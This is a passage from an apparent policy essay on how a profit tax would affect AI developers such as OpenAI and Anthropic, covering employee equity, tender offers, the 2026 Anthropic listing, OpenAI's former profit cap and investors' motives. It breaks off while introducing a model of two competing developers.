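Coxon gave up his shares, which makes his warning more credible than the same words from someone still employed at the company. A sceptic can say that staff talk about catastrophe because it makes their product sound powerful and their shares valuable, and signing a letter doesn't refute this. Coxon left two months before he could have kept some of his shares, so he either felt some urgency or wanted people to believe him.

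He has not said how much the shares were worth, and he still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain if customers or researchers left Anthropic. But he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, so he was probably not trying to raise its value. More than 100 million people saw his posts, and fame is useful to a campaigner.

Coxon told Mills that he had not known Anthropic to compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. His resignation is therefore better evidence of his own priorities than of misconduct by Anthropic.

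Coxon also explained why he thought his former colleagues carried on. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. People at Anthropic understood them well, he wrote, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries the whole thread in Turkish. Coxon told Mills there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He was describing the founders' argument from fear, which he rejected, and his account suggests that it had spread well beyond the founders at Anthropic.

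### Those who stay

Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed at the company. Another Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public," as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed Coxon's posts, and six people told the newspaper that some employees were urging executives to pause.

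Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, has published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a Czech report by Smartmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

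Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It approached people it knew, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. Safety staff can justify staying more easily than other employees can. Someone who works on making training runs faster, for example, would find it harder to give Nanda's answer.

People who stay in a well-paid job that they consider dangerous also need to justify staying to themselves, and may come to believe a reason that is only partly true. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind similarly advises viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. She is right about the incentive, though it should lead staff to understate the danger, unless they think fear helps the company sell its products.

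### Why the companies move faster than these staff want

The gap between what staff want and what their companies do is probably smaller than the headlines suggest. The letter asked for the ability to slow down, and no developer opposed it. By September some employees wanted an actual pause, and the companies granted parts of it. Fortune (2026) partly attributes the summer's pauses in training to staff concern, although the hacking incidents would have been reason enough.

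Most of the remaining gap could exist even if staff mean what they say. An employee can want every company to slow down without wanting his own to do so alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies generally believe that the pace of development may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no single developer can risk slowing down alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote beside his signature, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

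Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disagrees. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* makes the same point about the leading start-ups, and lists profit among the obstacles, along with competition and President Trump's opposition. It adds that OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public while it continues its safety work.

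Staff have more power over the pace of AI development than they have used. In 2023 OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman back as chief executive within days by threatening to leave, but no developer's staff are known to have made a similar threat to get a slowdown. Perhaps most of them do not want their own company to slow down alone, or perhaps leaving would cost them too much. Microsoft had offered all of OpenAI's employees jobs, and Altman's return protected the value of their shares. A mass resignation to slow AI would put that value at risk, and a rival that hired the people who left would have no reason to slow down either.

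Resignations can also change the results of later surveys. If the people most worried about speed are the most likely to leave, each departure makes the remaining staff slightly more willing, on average, to carry on. A later survey would then show less support for slowing down even if nobody had changed their mind.

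## Employee shares and share sales

Most people who build frontier models own shares in their employer. If the company fell to third place, their salaries might barely change, but their shares would lose much of their value. Shares therefore give staff a financial reason to care about the race even if they joined for the science or the mission. A tax on company profits can also reach employees through their shares, because a share is a claim on after-tax profits.

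### Pay at OpenAI in 2015 and 2016

In June 2015 Altman proposed a way for OpenAI to avoid this. He told Musk that researchers should have "significant financial upside" that was "uncorrelated to what they build". The non-profit would pay them a competitive salary, and they would get shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. Researchers could then have become rich even if OpenAI built nothing valuable. Musk objected in November that this would muddy people's incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it.

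Three days before OpenAI's launch that December, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement. Both drafts included a warning that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". OpenAI left this out of the published announcement and described the work as difficult instead.

When Altman heard about DeepMind's counter-offers on the morning of the launch, he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the team were all "motivated by the mission" but that a raise would be a good signal. About an hour later he reported that people were in high spirits and saying "bring on the deepmind offers". OpenAI still gave the founding team a raise, which took their salaries to $275,000.

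In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what other companies were paying or offering the people OpenAI had hired or wanted to hire.

- DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 a year, and he thought he could easily get $300,000.
- Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year.
- Facebook was paying Andrew Tulloch $800,000 a year, much of it in shares.
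- Google was paying Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares.
- Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, presumably with shares on top.

Schulman and Zaremba were already at OpenAI. Zaremba had given up roughly $1 million a year, which is good evidence that he wanted something besides money. Tulloch nearly accepted but worried about "such a large paycut" and stayed at Facebook. Goodfellow told Brockman that money was not his main concern but that he wanted to be able to buy a house. He joined, and OpenAI's tax filings show that it paid him more than $800,000 that year. So the mission persuaded some researchers to accept far less than they could earn elsewhere, but OpenAI had to pay others close to the market rate.

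At that point nobody at OpenAI owned a share whose price depended on its success. After it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it began paying staff with units that entitled them to part of its future profits.

### From a grant to cash

Unlisted companies usually give staff one of two kinds of equity. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, normally what the share is worth on the day of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once certain conditions are met. Both vest gradually, so anyone who leaves early loses whatever has not yet vested.

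Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options at $1.30 each when he joined in 2024. A quarter vested after a year and the rest vest monthly over three more years, Financial Express reports. Dario Amodei's restricted stock units also required that the registration of Anthropic's shares for public sale take effect. An employee with units like these gets nothing from them until the company is ready to list, however long he has worked there.

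An unlisted company's shares have no daily price. Their value changes mainly when the company raises money and new investors decide what to pay. The table shows the gain on 100,000 options that Anthropic granted in June 2025 at $2.38 each, assuming all had vested and the employee had kept them all.

| Date | Share price | Gain before tax |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 (grant) | $2.38 | $0 |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | $1.5 million |
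| April 2026 (staff share sale) | $25.91 | $2.4 million |
| 19 November 2026 (offer price) | $83.00 | $8.1 million |
| 19 November 2026 (close of first day) | $97.17 | $9.5 million |

The employee's gain at each step depended on what investors thought of Anthropic's prospects. If its models had fallen behind, investors would probably have paid less, because customers switch quickly to better models. Vesting adds to the pressure, because someone with two years of vesting left needs the company to stay near the front for two more years, and by then she has usually received new grants that vest even later.

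### Tender offers

Until a company goes public, its staff can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this repeatedly.

| Company | Date | Amount | Company valuation | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| Anthropic | Mid-2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | Anthropic |
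| OpenAI | October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Group of investors |
| Anthropic | February to April 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $350 billion | Outside investors |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

The company decides who may sell and how much. In 2025 Anthropic let only people with at least two years' service sell, and they could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The 2026 sale required 12 months' service, according to a Bloomberg source cited in The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. Such rules give people a reason to stay until the next sale.

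Share sales also help companies keep staff whom rivals are trying to hire, as Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* points out about the October 2025 sale. But they also make it easier for staff to leave, because someone with a few million dollars can afford to resign. Staff of the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

Staff have not always sold as much as they could. Buyers had lined up $5 billion to $6 billion for Anthropic's 2026 sale, but staff and other holders sold only $4.66 billion, according to the company's prospectus, as cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. In OpenAI's October 2025 sale, staff sold about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion the company had authorised. Some may have wanted to put off a tax bill, but the most likely explanation is that many expected the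 price to rise. Anthropic's offer price seven months later was more than three times what the buyers had paid.

Unlike in earlier sales, OpenAI bought the shares itself in the August 2026 sale, and the price was unchanged from its last funding round in March, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Staff were used to the price rising at every sale.

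### What Anthropic's staff own

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its staff held about 1.8 billion options, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts their total value at $232 billion for about 5,300 employees. That averages $44 million each, though former employees probably hold some of the awards.

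Most employees have much less than the average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 people hold more than $100 million and that 96% of staff hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested shares. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports both estimates and notes that they come from models, since the prospectus doesn't disclose what individual employees own. The estimates probably differ partly because Sacra left out unvested shares and assumed a lower company value.

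Unvested shares matter a great deal at a company as young as Anthropic. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four-fifths of its present staff have joined since, and most of them have years of vesting ahead. The early employees, who may have the most influence, have vested the most and paid the least, with options granted up to 2023 costing an average of 52 cents a share.

Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. It is too soon to know whether newly rich employees will leave, a question Palazzolo raised in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing.

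### Brockman's stake and the founders' pledges

Brockman's stake in OpenAI, worth almost $30 billion, is the clearest case of an executive with a large fortune at risk in the race. A 10% change in OpenAI's value changes his wealth by about $3 billion, three times the $1 billion he asked how to reach in his journal in 2017. He also held stakes in two OpenAI suppliers, the chip maker Cerebras and the cloud company CoreWeave. Sherwood News reports that he testified to having taken part in discussions about OpenAI's deals with both companies while he held the stakes, and that he believed he had disclosed the stakes to a director.

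In December 2026 Brockman wrote a memo that made "time-discounted revenue" OpenAI's main goal before a stock market listing planned for 2027, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin 2026). This measure counts a dollar earned soon as worth more than a dollar earned later, so it gives the company a reason to release products early, whatever its rivals are doing. Brockman would gain personally if the memo worked, but a president with no shares might have written the same thing, since OpenAI reportedly had stalled sales growth and needed to persuade investors.

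In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its founders' pledges to give away 80% of their stakes as voluntary and revocable. The pledges are still better evidence than a statement about the mission, because breaking a public promise would be embarrassing. In the offering, each founder sold about 3.4 million shares, just over 1% of their holding, worth $280 million at the offer price.

A pledge to give money away weakens a founder's personal reason to get richer but not his wish for a high share price. A founder who intends to give away $16 billion can do more good, as he sees it, if the shares double. Anthropic has built the same incentive into the company by giving its Public Benefit Fund shares worth about $70 billion at the offer price, and its board may give the fund more as the share price passes certain levels.

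### The staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, staff were about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Over the weekend the sale came into doubt. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. Microsoft publicly promised to match their pay.

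Signing the letter made financial sense, since Altman's return was the surest way to save the share sale, which went ahead early the next year. But people who admired Altman or feared losing years of work also had reason to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, later said staff had heard that the company would collapse unless he returned. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how much each motive mattered.

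The letter is better evidence of what staff would not accept. The signers complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors' view was a defensible reading of the charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it in some circumstances, but almost nobody on the staff was willing to act on it. Most of them may have sincerely believed that the mission needed OpenAI, but that belief also suited anyone who owned its shares.

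### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with its competitors by hiring their researchers, with pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down $125 million over four years, then accepted when Zuckerberg doubled the offer. Several OpenAI researchers also joined Meta, though one of them, Lucas Beyer, denied receiving the $100 million signing bonus that Altman had described.

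Others refused. Wired reported in July that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, and that none had accepted. One of its founders, Andrew Tulloch, had hesitated over OpenAI's pay cut in 2016. According to the Wall Street Journal, he refused a package from Meta that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta called that description inaccurate. He did join Meta in October.

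Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and that the company would not make special counter-offers. He thought Meta was trying to buy agreement with the mission, which money could not buy. But these employees already owned Anthropic shares. Anthropic's value rose more than twentyfold between its 2025 buyback and its listing, so a researcher who kept shares worth $5 million in the summer of 2025 might have had about $100 million by the end of 2026, even after some dilution. Nobody could have counted on such a gain, but an employee who expected a large rise could have refused Meta for purely financial reasons.

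Taking an offer is not clear evidence of greed either. Zuckerberg said that the researchers he was recruiting wanted few people to manage and as many chips as possible, and Meta could provide the chips. The offers do show that developers believed shares and cash could persuade some of the best researchers to switch employers. But those who accepted went from one developer to another, so we can learn little from their choices about who would leave the race.

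### Exit terms and interview questions

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to cancel departing employees' vested shares. It could also exclude former staff from tender offers, according to documents that Vox published. An unlisted share that its owner can't sell is worth little, so controlling sales gave OpenAI nearly as much leverage as cancelling the shares would have. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested shares, but the threat could still have kept people quiet.

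A stock market listing removes much of this leverage. Once the selling restrictions end, a former Anthropic employee can sell to anyone and criticise the company the next day. She still loses money if her criticism lowers the share price before she sells.

To identify applicants who care most about money, Anthropic asks them how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to an Axios account retold by Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* adds that an anonymous applicant admitted in an unverified online post that they would be unhappy. Anthropic probably learns little from the answers, because applicants can easily guess which one it prefers. Asking the question still suggests that its leaders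 take the problem seriously, and Amodei has reportedly worried that large sums would make it harder to keep people committed to the mission.

### What a profit tax would do to staff

Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $0.5 million and receives shares worth $2 million a year. These figures are invented but realistic. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) reports that staff of OpenAI's British subsidiary averaged about £791,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares in 2025.

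If a profit tax halves the value of the shares, the engineer's pay falls from $2.5 million to $1.5 million. That is still six times the $250,000 she might earn as a professor. Even if the shares became worthless, her salary would be twice the professor's.

Moving to a university would cost her $2.25 million a year without the tax and $1.25 million with it. The tax would make her leave only if the non-financial benefits of moving are worth between those two amounts to her. Few people are likely to be in that range, but they would include some of the staff most worried about AI, and their departure could weaken opposition to racing inside the company.

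She would have little reason to move to another American developer, because the tax would lower the value of its shares too. But the tax would make a trading firm's offer of $2 million in cash better than her present job, when it would otherwise be worse. The same would be true of a $2 million cash offer from a foreign developer, although she would still be working in the race if she took it.

Her employer could also protect her by granting twice as many shares at the lower price. New hires would then earn as much as before, at the other shareholders' expense. Existing grants would lose value unless the company added to them. The loss would be heaviest for recent recruits with options. If the share price fell from $83 to $41.50, an option to buy at $2.38 would lose slightly more than half its value, but an option to buy at $83 would be worthless unless the price recovered.

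The average Anthropic employee owns about 0.003% of the company, so if her extra work adds $10 million to its value, her own shares gain about $300. A profit tax that halved this gain would hardly affect how late she stays at the office. Staff work long hours for other reasons, such as that they want a promotion, don't want to let colleagues down or want to solve the problem first, and a profit tax would not weaken these motives much.

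The tax might even keep some people in the race longer. An engineer who plans to leave once she has earned $10 million needs four years at $2.5 million a year but almost seven at $1.5 million, ignoring income tax and living costs.

A tax would probably have more effect on what staff are willing to support as a group. Suppose their company considers pausing alone, and the pause would cut its value by a fifth. An employee with $44 million in shares would lose about $9 million. If a tax had already halved the value of the shares, she would lose about $4.5 million. She would have less reason to oppose the pause, or to threaten to resign over it as OpenAI's staff did over Altman's firing. But $4.5 million is still nine years of the engineer's salary, so she would need strong convictions to ignore the loss.

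## Investors' expected returns

A developer whose leaders care nothing about profit still has to pay for chips and electricity. If its customers don't cover these costs, investors must, and most investors buy shares for future after-tax profit. A profit tax could slow such a developer mainly by lowering the value of each share, so that it has to sell more shares to raise the same sum.

### The price of raising money

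If a developer raises $100 billion and is worth $2 trillion including the new money, the new investors get 5% of the company. If a profit tax halves the company's value to $1 trillion, they get 10% for the same $100 billion. Economists call the resulting fall in existing shareholders' percentage stakes dilution.

Only a very large tax would greatly reduce investors' expected returns. Today's share prices already reflect the 21% federal tax, which leaves investors 79 cents of each dollar of profit. To halve the investors' share, Congress would have to raise the total rate to about 60%.

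Deductions can also cancel a profit tax's effect on the cost of raising money. Suppose a new 50% tax halves a developer's value to $1 trillion, but the developer can immediately deduct the whole $100 billion it is spending from other profits. Its tax bill falls by $50 billion, so it needs only $50 billion from investors and sells 5% of itself, the same share as without the tax. A developer without other profits has to wait for the saving, so it must sell closer to 10%. The tax therefore makes raising money more expensive mainly for developers that are losing money, which are also the ones that most need investors.

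Each funding round further dilutes existing shareholders. If a developer raises money five times and sells 5% each time, its original shareholders keep 77% of their original share. If it has to sell 10% each time, they keep 59%.

A founder with fixed voting rights keeps control however many shares he sells, so he can keep selling them as long as anybody will buy. He can even raise money for work that loses money for shareholders. Suppose his company is worth $1.9 trillion and he wants $100 billion for a training run that will add only $40 billion to its value, because most of what he hopes to gain is not profit. New investors will still pay if they get shares worth $100 billion, about 5% of the company. The existing shareholders then lose $60 billion, or 3% of what they had. If a 50% tax halves both the company's value and the value the run adds, and the company can deduct nothing, they lose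 $80 billion, or 8% of the halved value. Although they cannot outvote him, they can sell their shares.

New investors refuse at any price only when the whole company would be worth less than the money it wants from them.

| Company's value without the tax | Share sold to raise $100 billion | Value if a tax halves it | Share sold to raise $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 5% | $1 trillion | 10% |
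| $400 billion | 25% | $200 billion | 50% |
| $150 billion | 67% | $75 billion | Impossible |

Anthropic's stock market listing gives a rough idea of how a large developer reacts to a lower valuation. In October 2026, observers expected the company to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. After it showed investors more of its finances, some of them cut their estimates to about $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Raising the profit tax from 21% to 41% would lower the valuation by about the same proportion.

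Anthropic increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million rather than raise less money, The Tech Portal reports. It sold them at $83 each and sold another $26 billion of shares privately to six chip and cloud companies. About $2 billion of the proceeds went to the founders. The company got roughly $105 billion for 7% of its shares, counting staff options. At a $2 trillion valuation, it would have given up about 5% for the same amount. The comparison is imperfect because demand for the shares was strong, and Anthropic priced them above its planned range of $70 to $78.

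A smaller tax increase might be hard to see in the share price. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at just over $97. That 13% fall is about as large as the one investors should expect if Congress raised the tax from 21% to 31%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's October prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes and similar agreements, which give investors a right to shares in return for money they have already put in. Investors came to value the company much more highly, so the shares it owed them became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.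 Mowshowitz adds that the notes have in effect already become shares.

Its operating loss, which excludes such items, was only $693 million. Operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and the company spent just $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It rented nearly all its computing power.

On 2 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to add the third quarter, in which it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it usually pays, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would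 have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

OpenAI is much further from making a profit. The table compares the two companies' third-quarter 2026 results and their latest share sales.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation, November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
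| Money raised, November 2026 | About $105 billion | $11 billion |

OpenAI's results come from an investor presentation, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes based on press reports. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not quite comparable. According to a Russian article, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make for it, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

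OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.1 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion that year, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

A profit tax would probably have collected little or nothing from either company in 2026, although taxable profit is not the same as operating profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of the year. It raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and its November listing brought the total from the two sales to about $170 billion. Investors paid that much because they expect profits years from now.

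The effect of a profit tax would depend on what investors expect in the 2030s, including whether a later Congress will keep the tax. If they thought a 60% rate had an even chance of still being in force when the profits arrived, Anthropic's value would fall by a quarter instead of a half.

Their guesses about profit are unreliable too. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue, an estimate of a year's sales at the current pace, at about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

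Anthropic may owe little tax even after it starts making large profits. American companies can usually deduct the gains that staff make on shares they receive as pay, and Anthropic's staff held awards worth about $232 billion when it went public. If most of that becomes deductible, it could offset a similar amount of profit under the ordinary corporate tax. A tax on excess profits would have the same problem unless Congress disallowed the deduction.

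### How long the money lasts

A higher price for capital slows a developer only when it needs more capital, and Anthropic can wait longer than most before raising more. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November sales bring that to about $237 billion. But in early November its purchase and lease commitments came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and it expects to incur half of them by the end of 2030. Broadcom accounts for about $161 billion, Google for $121 billion, SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion and Amazon for $110 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

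About $210 billion of the amount due by 2030 must therefore come from customers or further share sales. If revenue keeps growing as it has, customers could easily cover it, and a fall in the share price would hardly affect Anthropic's pace.

The contracts also limit what a tax could do. Tully puts the total value of seven of Anthropic's computing deals at $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that amount. If a tax made new capital scarce in 2028, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the computing it had already ordered. It could cut spending on salaries or safety research, but those cuts would not slow the race and might make it more dangerous.

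Customers have made no such promises. Anthropic's five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop buying at any time, the Los Angeles Times reports. If they stopped, Anthropic would need investors quickly, and a tax that had halved its value would cost it a great deal. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may need more financing "sooner than expected", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

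OpenAI is already closer to that position. The $11 billion it raised in November is the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. The full $20 billion would cover about five and a half months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, though OpenAI also has money from earlier rounds.

Developers short of money have so far found other sources rather than slow down. Altman had called advertising a "last resort", but Landymore notes that OpenAI put advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Anthropic made a similar compromise. CNBC reported in 2024 that it had ruled out Saudi money on security grounds, but in July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators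 and said he was not thrilled about it, but thought that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital.

The memo is good evidence that the need for money constrains a developer whose leaders have other aims, because Amodei wrote it for his own staff and it made him look worse. It also suggests that a tax would first change where the money comes from. A developer that could raise less from American investors might turn to foreign governments, sell more advertising or release products sooner before cutting its computing budget.

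### OpenAI's cap on profits

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit. This arrangement lasted six years and was close to a windfall tax.

Investors backed OpenAI anyway. The first included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Khosla invested $50 million, which could return up to $5 billion under the cap. Microsoft followed with $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI had said that later investors would get lower multiples, and Fortune reported in 2023 that Microsoft could earn at most $92 billion in profit on $13 billion, about seven times its money.

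A cap this high may remove most of an investor's expected gain and still leave the investment worth making. Suppose, with invented figures, that a start-up has a 90% chance of failing and returning nothing, a 9% chance of returning 20 times the investment and a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times. The expected return is 11.8 times the investment, and a cap of 100 times reduces it to 2.8. An investor who needs 10% a year for ten years, or about 2.6 times his money, would still invest. A cap of 20 times would reduce the expected return to 2, and he would refuse.

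As the sums grew, investors began to demand an end to the cap. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round and provide $30 billion of it. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring two months before the deadline, and SoftBank paid the rest of its money in December.

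Under the new arrangement, investors and staff hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all returns above the caps and received 26% of the company. It also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, so it keeps a small part of its earlier claim on very high returns.

Investors accepted OpenAI's profit caps while they seemed unlikely to matter and objected once they began to, which fits the view that investors pay for the profit they expect to keep. The caps allowed investors and staff a little over $250 billion in total. When OpenAI was worth a few billion dollars, hardly anyone expected payouts to reach that figure. By November 2026 investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, so similar caps would have taken much of what they were paying for.

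It is harder to say how much less money OpenAI would have raised if it had kept the cap. Nobody found out whether SoftBank would have withheld the $20 billion. Besides removing the cap, the restructuring gave investors ordinary shares and a simpler path to a stock market listing, and they may have wanted those as much as higher returns. OpenAI's leaders also wanted the change, so a deadline from investors may have helped them negotiate with the state officials who had to agree to the restructuring.

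OpenAI was also the only large developer with such a cap. Investors who disliked it could buy shares in Anthropic or xAI instead. A tax on every American developer would leave them fewer alternatives, so they might accept a tighter limit on their returns than they accepted from OpenAI. But the money above OpenAI's cap would have gone to a charity that controlled the company, and some investors may have minded that less than a payment to the Treasury.

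The cap on investors' returns did not make OpenAI slow. The company released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023 while the cap applied, and those releases did more than anything else to start the present race. A windfall tax with a threshold in the hundreds of billions of dollars would probably have had as little effect at that stage.

### Investors who want something besides profit

Many of the largest investors in AI developers also sell to them. Daily Sabah reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion, and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

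A supplier that invests in a developer gets part of its money back as sales. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends all of it on chips that cost $5 billion to make. The chip maker has in effect paid $5 billion for shares worth $10 billion. If a tax then halves the shares' value, the chip maker breaks even, before its own taxes, while an ordinary investor loses half its money. Suppliers should therefore be willing to keep funding a developer after other investors have stopped.

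Amazon and Google also care about the value of their shares in Anthropic. At the offer price, each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion, much more than either is likely to earn soon by selling Anthropic computing power. But a supplier that owns part of a developer can charge it more for computing, which moves profit from the developer's accounts to the supplier's. A tax on AI profits that covered only developers would miss this profit and encourage suppliers to shift more of it.

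The government investment funds of Abu Dhabi and Qatar might accept a lower return in exchange for a close relationship with a leading AI developer, because both governments want data centres at home and access to advanced chips. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, and Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic in 2025.

Some early money came from people who cared mainly about the mission. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about extinction from AI, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Donors gave OpenAI about $130 million while it was a pure non-profit. These investors and donors would probably have ignored a profit tax, but their contributions are small by current standards. All the donations to OpenAI would now pay for little more than one day of its operating losses.

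Public shareholders have the fewest reasons to invest other than profit, so as a group they should be the most sensitive to a tax. But some will buy regardless. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100, a list of the largest companies on that exchange, after 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal. If it joins, funds that track the list must buy its shares at whatever price other investors have set.

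The OpenAI Foundation is an unusual shareholder because it is a charity and generally pays no income tax on dividends or on gains from selling shares. A profit tax would still reduce its returns, because OpenAI would pay the tax before any money reached its owners. The tax would move money from the Foundation's grants to whatever Congress chose to fund.

Dilution would add to the loss. If OpenAI raised money five more times and sold 5% each time, the Foundation's 26% would shrink to about 20%. At 10% each time it would shrink to about 15%.

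## Which developers a profit tax would favour

A profit tax reduces the value of winning by a larger share for a developer that mostly wants money than for one that mostly wants something else. It can therefore change which developer is likely to win as well as how fast they all work.

### One tax rate, two developers

Suppose two developers each value winning at 100. The commercial developer gets 90 of that from money and 10 from everything else, while the mission-driven developer gets 40 from money and 60 from everything else, which could mean curing diseases but also fame or control. In the contest model described earlier, each spends 25 when there is no tax and has a 50% chance of winning.

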